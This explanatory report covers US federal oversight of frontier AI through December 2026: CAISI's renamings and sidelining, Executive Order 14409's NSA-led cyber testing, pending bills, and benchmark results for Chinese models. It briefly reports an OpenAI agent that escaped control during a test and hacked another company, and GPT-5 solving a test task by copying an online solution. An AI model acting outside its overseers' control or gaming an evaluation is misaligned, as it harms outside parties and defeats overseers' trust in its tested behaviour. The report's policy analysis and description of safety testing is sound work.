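# Federal oversight boards for frontier AI and their authority over defence and other government AI

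## What is a frontier AI oversight board, and what does its jurisdiction mean?

A frontier AI oversight board is a multi-member body assigned by law or executive order to assess the risks of the most capable AI models. It may only give advice, or it may also set binding rules. In early December 2026 the United States had no single such board. It had a testing centre in the Commerce Department, classified testing under the National Security Agency, and a White House task force. Many bills in Congress would add boards and regulators with more authority. Whether any of these bodies may examine the AI that the government uses, especially in defence and intelligence, depends largely on how each order or bill defines its terms.

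Five American institutions matter most. The Commerce Department houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the testing centre CAISI. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and, under a 2026 executive order, sets the threshold at which a model's cyber skills call for special handling. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, contains the NSA and also uses frontier models. According to ODNI's *Leadership* page, the Director of National Intelligence, a post Jay Clayton has held since August 2026, heads the country's intelligence agencies. The director now also chairs the White House task force. Congress writes the statutes and approves the funding.

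CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to a note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

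### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, repairing software or looking for a way into a computer network. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so each law or order defines frontier models in its own way.

Two bills define their scope by the computing power used to train a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses the same figure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress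 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), defines frontier models by what they can do. It covers models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and models that someone could modify to do so. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns only cyber capabilities. Under the order, a model that passes a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

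| Order or bill | Where the line falls | Who can move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| S. 5061 (Warner) | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk | A new board, through technical evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 training operations | A new Commerce under secretary, upwards only |
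| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 training operations | The Energy Secretary proposes and Congress must approve |

These definitions can classify the same model differently. A small, efficiently trained model that is very good at breaking into networks could meet the order's threshold but fall outside both of the bills that count computing power. A model that is dangerous only in biology could meet Warner's definition but not the order's. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, whereas a capability test requires a model to run it on. But the FRONTIER Act would let the official in charge raise its computing threshold and not lower it, which is an odd choice if training a model of a given capability keeps taking less computing power.

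Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Most customers of the leading companies never hold them and instead send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter answers, keep logs and cut off access. A customer with the weights can install the model on a closed network and retrain it there, and the developer may never learn what the model does. A thief can do the same, so the House bill lists the theft of weights among its "critical safety incidents".

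### What an evaluation looks for

A risk evaluation is a set of tests meant to establish what harm a model could do, or help someone do. Official lists of harms have become quite similar. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in CAISI's mandate. The White House task force has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, also includes cyber, chemical and biological threats, and adds loss of human control, including agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that escape from secure test environments.

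In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of an autonomous agent during a security test and that the agent had hacked into another company. Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* traces the sudden demand for federal action to that disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

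An evaluation measures a model under test conditions, with particular tools attached and particular safeguards on or off. A test of the model alone cannot predict everything that will happen once a hospital or an air force connects it to its own data and staff. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is a separate step that requires a standard. Under the House bill, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk.

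Pre-release access means government access to a model for testing before the developer offers it to customers. It matters because a release is hard to undo, and close to impossible to undo once the weights are public. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has obtained this access by agreement. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier arrangements for NIST to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The executive order invites developers to give access for up to 30 days before a model goes to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public launch. Warner's bill would instead require providers to give the NSA a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before the model enters commerce.

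### Four kinds of body

Bodies that judge AI risk differ most in what happens when a developer ignores them.

An advisory committee studies a problem and reports on it. The White House task force that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force is one example. It has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and possible standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump announced it on 4 October, five days after six companies signed the Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. A developer that disregards such a committee risks displeasing the president but faces no legal penalty.

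A testing centre examines models and passes its findings to others. One such centre, CAISI, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST. A company can decline to take part, and a bad result does not in itself stop a release.

A standard-setting board decides what counts as dangerous, or as good practice, for developers in general. Warner's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, for example, would be part of NIST and would determine which capabilities make a model risky enough to fall under the law. Five federal officials, including the NSA director, would choose members, and the Commerce Secretary would add experts from outside government. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the NSA would examine each new model instead of the board. The Attorney General would enforce the law, with fines of at least $100,000 a day.

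A regulator with the power to block AI models can either require testing before any release or let companies release models freely unless an official intervenes. Hawley and Blumenthal propose mandatory testing before release, at the Department of Energy. The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also working in September on a draft that included a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

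An oversight body can have strong powers but a narrow jurisdiction. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill from December 2024 that is now dead, would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the deployment of risky models. AGORA, a database of AI laws, classes the bill as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government (AGORA, 2024).

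### What a president can order and what Congress must enact

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to assemble a task force, start a voluntary testing programme and tell agencies to use powers they already have. An order cannot appropriate money, and it cannot by itself create a new licensing regime for private companies. In keeping with these limits, Executive Order 14409 operates within existing law and available funds, and its section on frontier models disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted that it is unclear who will pay for some of the new tasks, and that the scheme would have a gap in coverage if a major developer stayed out.

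Presidents can also rescind executive orders whenever they want. President Biden issued his main AI order on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The executive branch still has some power over companies. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. It did so through export controls, a power Congress had granted years earlier for other purposes. A statute is necessary to create a general duty to submit models, new fines, or an office that a later president cannot dissolve alone. Trahan criticized the Super Intelligence Force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

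Congress has not yet passed a law defining a frontier AI oversight board. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's bill in the Senate. Democrats won both chambers in November, but on 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus about which ideas could make it into a final law.

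By contrast, a president can set rules for the government's own AI at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies without waiting for Congress, because they belong to the executive branch. Trump did this on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, in which he directed the national security agencies to adopt frontier models faster and ensure they are reliable and controllable. The memorandum replaced an earlier one on the subject, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, and a later president could replace it just as easily.

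### The three questions inside "jurisdiction"

A body's jurisdiction, or remit, is what it has legal authority to examine. It depends on which organisations the law binds and which models and uses it covers.

The main distinction among organisations is between the developer, which trains a model, and the deployer, which uses it and may be a government agency. The American bills mostly bind developers and sellers. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Public reporting duties apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, while outside assessments apply only to far larger companies. An agency that only buys a model is not a developer under this definition.

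The thresholds described above determine which models a law covers at first, but models can change later. If an agency retrains a model on its own records, it is not obvious whether the result is a new model or still the one that the testers tested. The House bill would leave regulators to write criteria for when a modification is substantial.

Limits on use are easy to overlook because they tend to be buried in the definitions. The House bill still binds the developer and covers the model, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Executive Order 14409 also divides responsibility for cyber defence by use, assigning national security systems (roughly, those for intelligence, military command and weapons) to one set of officials, the Pentagon's systems to another, and civilian agencies' systems to a third.

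Suppose a company sells one model to the public by online subscription, and also to a benefits agency and a military command. The agency uses it to flag claims that look fraudulent. The command installs the weights on a classified network, retrains the model on intelligence reports and uses it to rank possible targets. Before the public launch, a board reviewed the model and found that its safeguards held up against requests for help with malware and pathogens.

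That finding is of little use to someone whose benefits stop because the model wrongly flagged their claim. The harm is real but far too small for a test of catastrophic risk to detect, and the board's founding law may not bind the agency that chose to rely on the model. The military command would be even harder for the board to oversee. Its retrained version differs somewhat from the one the board examined, the safeguards may be gone, and the work is secret. Warner's bill would sponsor board members for Top Secret clearance, but permission to read classified information would not give them authority to inspect a military system. If the company had built a version only for the command, a review triggered by public release might never have happened.

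Other officials, under other rules, may well check what the benefits agency and the command are doing. The central question is whether a federal body with authority to judge the risks of a frontier model keeps that authority when the user is the government, especially a military command or an intelligence agency.

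## Which federal bodies have assessed frontier AI since 2023, and what became of them?

The federal bodies that have assessed frontier models since 2023 have mostly examined companies and their products, rather than the government's own AI. Their legal basis has been weak because President Biden created most of them by presidential order, and President Trump could repeal the order, dismiss the members or change the mission without asking Congress. Only the earliest effort required developers in general to hand over their test results.

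### The 2023 order and its reporting duty

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that were training the most powerful models, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

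The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The Commerce Department could later replace these figures.

The order called such a model a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, which the think tank CNAS (2023) reproduced, covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. Although the order is no longer in force, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill use the same 10^26 figure, and Warner's bill has nearly the same wording about dangerous tasks.

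The government began to enforce the duty in January 2024. According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard, which NIST was supposed to develop. Without that standard, Commerce would have had trouble comparing companies' results. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that companies needed to make their systems safe before release. But the order set no pass mark and gave Commerce no power to stop a release, so a company could comply by reporting its results, even if they were alarming.

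Trump repealed the earlier order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, after its reporting duty had been in operation for about a year. The Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble tasks in the repealed order, though the newer testing scheme is voluntary.

### The Homeland Security board

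Biden's order also led to the only body of this period that was called a board. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the official notice, limits the board to giving the Secretary of Homeland Security information, advice and recommendations on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, pipelines, transport systems and other essential services.

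The notice allowed up to 35 members besides the secretary. The secretary appointed them, could dismiss them at will, and chaired the board without a vote. Members served as representatives of particular interests, not as temporary government employees. The secretary also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and open their records. DHS cited the sensitivity of the subject as the reason.

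The board's more than 20 founding members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet (Shepardson, 2024, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*). Kathy Warden of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar were also members (Thropp, 2024), as were civil rights leaders and academics (department press release in SecurityInfoWatch, 2024, *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors*). But several of the companies that sold the models had a seat on the board that advised on their safe use, and the public had no right to observe its meetings.

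Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, said the board would cover all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, "from defense to energy", according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. The defence sector on the government's list is the defence industrial base, which consists largely of the contractors that make and service military equipment. The board could therefore advise Northrop Grumman on using AI in its factories, but the notice gave it no role in a military command's use of a model to choose targets.

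The board's main product was a voluntary framework that the department published in November 2024. It divided responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees. The repeal of Biden's order had already removed part of the board's legal basis. The rest came from the Homeland Security Act, under which such a board lapses after two years unless the secretary extends it, so the board would have needed an extension to continue past spring 2026.

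### The AI Safety Institute and the TRAINS taskforce

The Commerce Department's testing centre survived the repeal. Commerce had set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at Biden's direction. The institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and in November it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a wiki. These arrangements were voluntary for the companies, so they did not need the Defense Production Act.

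The institute was a small unit in a civilian standards agency, and some of the risks it wanted to measure involve secrets. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester needs to know how nuclear weapons work, and the people who know that mostly work for the Energy Department. On 20 November 2024 the institute therefore announced a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it would chair. NIST listed the founding members:

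- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- the National Institutes of Health

The members were to contribute specialists and equipment, develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. They would also run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

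TRAINS was still operating in May 2026, when NIST updated the taskforce's page to report participants from more than ten agencies. Its status since then is less clear. A month later, Executive Order 14409 assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA and other agencies. NIST's current mission statement for CAISI includes joint evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies but does not name the taskforce.

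The defence agencies on this membership list joined as testers, to help Commerce find out what new models could do. The announcement did not give the institute any access to the AI systems the members themselves ran, so the list is not evidence that a civilian body was overseeing military AI.

The NSA was a founding member of the TRAINS taskforce. By April 2026 it was also using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to the model because it was so good at hacking. NSA staff could learn a great deal about Mythos by testing it for the taskforce, but nobody at Commerce would learn from those tests what the NSA was using it for.

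### A new name and a new mission

Reported staff cuts threatened the institute in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that eliminating it would not make American companies more competitive. The administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In a statement quoted by The Daily Signal, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

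CAISI tests American models for dangerous capabilities but is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government, and these roles somewhat conflict. NIST also has it assess foreign models for security flaws, hidden backdoors and malign influence. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. It took its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, but little besides the terminology seems to have changed.

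For a while the centre grew more important under this mission. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It then had agreements with five of the leading American developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the Commerce Department had removed the section about the three new agreements from its website later in May, without explanation.

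Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became its head. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to NDTV. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. However, in a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026).

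CAISI's staff are well regarded, but its budget is small. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer described the group as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for CAISI, and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer put the funding of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost six times that total and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, counted only the regular $10 million and put it at one-eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

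### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

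There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, particularly while the flaws it exploits remain unfixed. But members of both parties objected to the halt. In a letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible and work alongside the NSA (Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's public findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and only copied in Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI.

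Despite the halt, on 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain of another Chinese model, followed six days later. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3's developer was about to release its weights, so publishing the assessments revealed little that a capable attacker could not find out alone.

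CAISI was publishing less even on Chinese models. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations. Khanna noted that the administration, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, had told CAISI to study both and publish the results as appropriate.

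A list of recent news from NIST includes guidance from the centre but no assessment of a particular model after the Kimi K3 study. AP's report in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research is therefore close to the truth about evaluations, but too broad. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents go out of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called this the first government effort of its kind. On 24 November NIST published a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

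Guidance of this sort is useful to people who run tests, but hospitals, banks and members of Congress need test results to know how a particular American model performed. AP compared the situation with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official. On 8 November, AP published a similar account from two former officials, who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts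 rest on unnamed sources. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told AP that the arrangement could politicise judgments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or bury findings the industry disliked. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, saw a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He considers the choice of the Director of National Intelligence to lead the Super Intelligence Force part of that shift, which he thinks harms consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

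Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decision-making.

CAISI lacked influence where it was. In June the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the centre played only a minor part in these decisions, which depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No company or agency is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

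Britain's institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has more influence across government. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and being that close to the head of government can help. The institute also has far more money, and its discoveries appear in public. The documents Anthropic and OpenAI released with Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 listed vulnerabilities the institute had found. Transformer found none from CAISI in those documents.

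The timing makes the hopeful reading harder to accept. If the Commerce official's account is right, Kratsios and Cairncross had been helping to run CAISI since about April. The halt to its reports and its sidelining over Mythos both came later, and Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the halt. White House involvement had therefore already taken away much of the centre's public voice without giving it an obvious say in decisions. A formal move might work out better if, for instance, it brought a permanent director and a larger budget, but neither had arrived when AP published its story.

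No statute guarantees the independence of CAISI, the centre that AP called an independent division of the Commerce Department. It belongs to an agency within that department, which answers to the president, and the Commerce Secretary and the White House set its duties. Its distance from politics was a matter of custom, which is why some members of Congress want to write the centre into law.

CAISI has a small role in the government's own use of AI. According to NIST, it has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a federal AI service. As an agreement between two executive agencies, the memorandum lets CAISI inform purchases but does not give it authority over what a department does with a model afterwards.

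## How does the government test a frontier model before release?

The federal government tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. CAISI has had testing agreements since 2024, and on 2 June 2026 Executive Order 14409 added a separate scheme for testing cyber capabilities, in which the NSA has the central role. No statute requires developers to take part in either. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, which has made it unclear how freely a company could refuse testing.

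### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing scheme. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of Defense acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department acting through NIST.

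The departments must first develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare models. The process must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Defense Department officials. Commerce is not among those consulted, although its testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to a CAISI announcement.

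The order then describes a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of early access, under conditions that protect the company's trade secrets. The developer and the government can also choose together which trusted partners receive the model next. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers get an equally capable tool.

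The 30-day period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The White House added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations after that draft.

The order tells the NSA to keep benchmarking whether or not companies cooperate, so developers cannot opt out of the agency's part (Breaking Defense, 2026). However, the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model. Without the developer's help, the agency would have to wait for the release and test the version anyone can buy or download.

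The last clause of section 3 disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order's other tasks mostly concern defence against AI-assisted attacks.

| Who | Task under the order |
| --- | --- |
| NSA director | Determines the threshold for covered frontier models |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the benchmarks and the voluntary framework |
| NIST | Advises on the benchmarks and the framework |
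| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair |
| CISA | Issues cyber defence directives to civilian agencies and helps them and local services obtain tools, including covered frontier models |
| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

Government agencies appear in the order mainly as targets of attack and as customers. CISA should help them obtain covered frontier models where appropriate, but section 3 includes no provision for testing how an agency uses them.

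The threshold covers only cyber skills, so the scheme also leaves out biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control. The OpenAI agent that broke into another company in July would probably have crossed a cyber threshold, but a benchmark of hacking skill would not have shown that it was likely to act without instructions. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards security against threats like cyberattacks. It also warned that the criteria could be too narrow, or the reviews too short, to catch important risks.

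CAISI still works on some of these dangers. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, which it developed with the centre and which contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they generally answered about half the questions correctly and usually answered even when they recognised the possible harm. Under the order's text, however, a worrying chemistry result does not affect whether a model counts as covered.

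### How testers evaluate a model

CAISI's agreements give some idea of how pre-release testing works. CAISI said in May that developers frequently hand over a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The NSA's benchmarks are secret, so the best available guide to a cyber evaluation is the latest one CAISI has published, a joint study with Britain on Kimi K3, which NIST updated on 12 August. It is an imperfect example of pre-release testing because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched the model a week before the study came out.

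One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the browser do something it should not. The benchmark records how far the model gets. At the lower levels, the model makes the software crash. At higher levels, it can read and write memory at will or redirect the running program. At the top level, it can run any code, which lets an attacker take over the target.

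Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the top level on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

The testers also used a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. The range, called "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The attack begins once the intruder has a way into the network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Models may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that they read and write. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best models had completed it in six and seven of ten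 attempts.

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the publicly sold versions, which have those safeguards on, may perform differently. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

CAISI combines results from many tasks into a single scale of cyber ability using item response theory, a statistical method borrowed from exam scoring. The method uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate how hard each task is and how able each model is. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve it about 91% of the time. A model 200 points ahead should solve it about 76% of the time. Kimi K3's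 place on the scale is less certain than that of other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

### From a test score to a real risk

One complete run through The Last Ones test shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself, once someone tells it to and gives it a way in. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed. By a standard statistical calculation, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

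Failure on a test is harder to interpret than success, because the same model might do better with a larger token allowance, better tools or hints from a skilled operator. An evaluation therefore establishes only a minimum for a model's abilities. Testers in a 30-day review may find less than attackers who have a year.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability. When CAISI reviewed its own test records, it found three instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a hacking task using a solution it had found online. Models can learn a widely distributed test during training, which is why Scale kept DualChem's data away from them. Even without these problems, a score may describe only the questions on the test. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) summarises NIST's February statistical guidance, which separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from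 accuracy on similar questions in general, and the two can differ.

The choice of test affects the ranking too. The British institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. On a software-engineering test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6. In the spring, CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind the American leaders and the gap to be growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted this with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. A threshold for covered frontier models will have the same problem, and a developer just above or below the line could reasonably ask which tests put it there.

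The gap between a simulated network and a real one is even larger. The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and contains a path its builders put there for an attacker to find. A bank with a competent security team would be a harder target. But a criminal with a working model can try thousands of organisations and needs only a few to be careless, so a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring.

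The harm a model causes also depends on who can use it and under what restrictions. Users who hold the weights can get round a model's safeguards, as NIST (2026) noted in its summary of the GLM-5.2 study, so two models with identical scores can pose different risks. One model can also pose different risks with different customers. A test with safeguards removed may be a better guide to what a military command could do with the model than to what the public could, but it would not show whether the command's use was accurate or lawful.

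### Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026

Neither the order nor a test score settles what result should stop a release. The administration faced that decision almost at once.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). On 12 June Commerce used its export authority, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to direct Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Warner's office, 2026).

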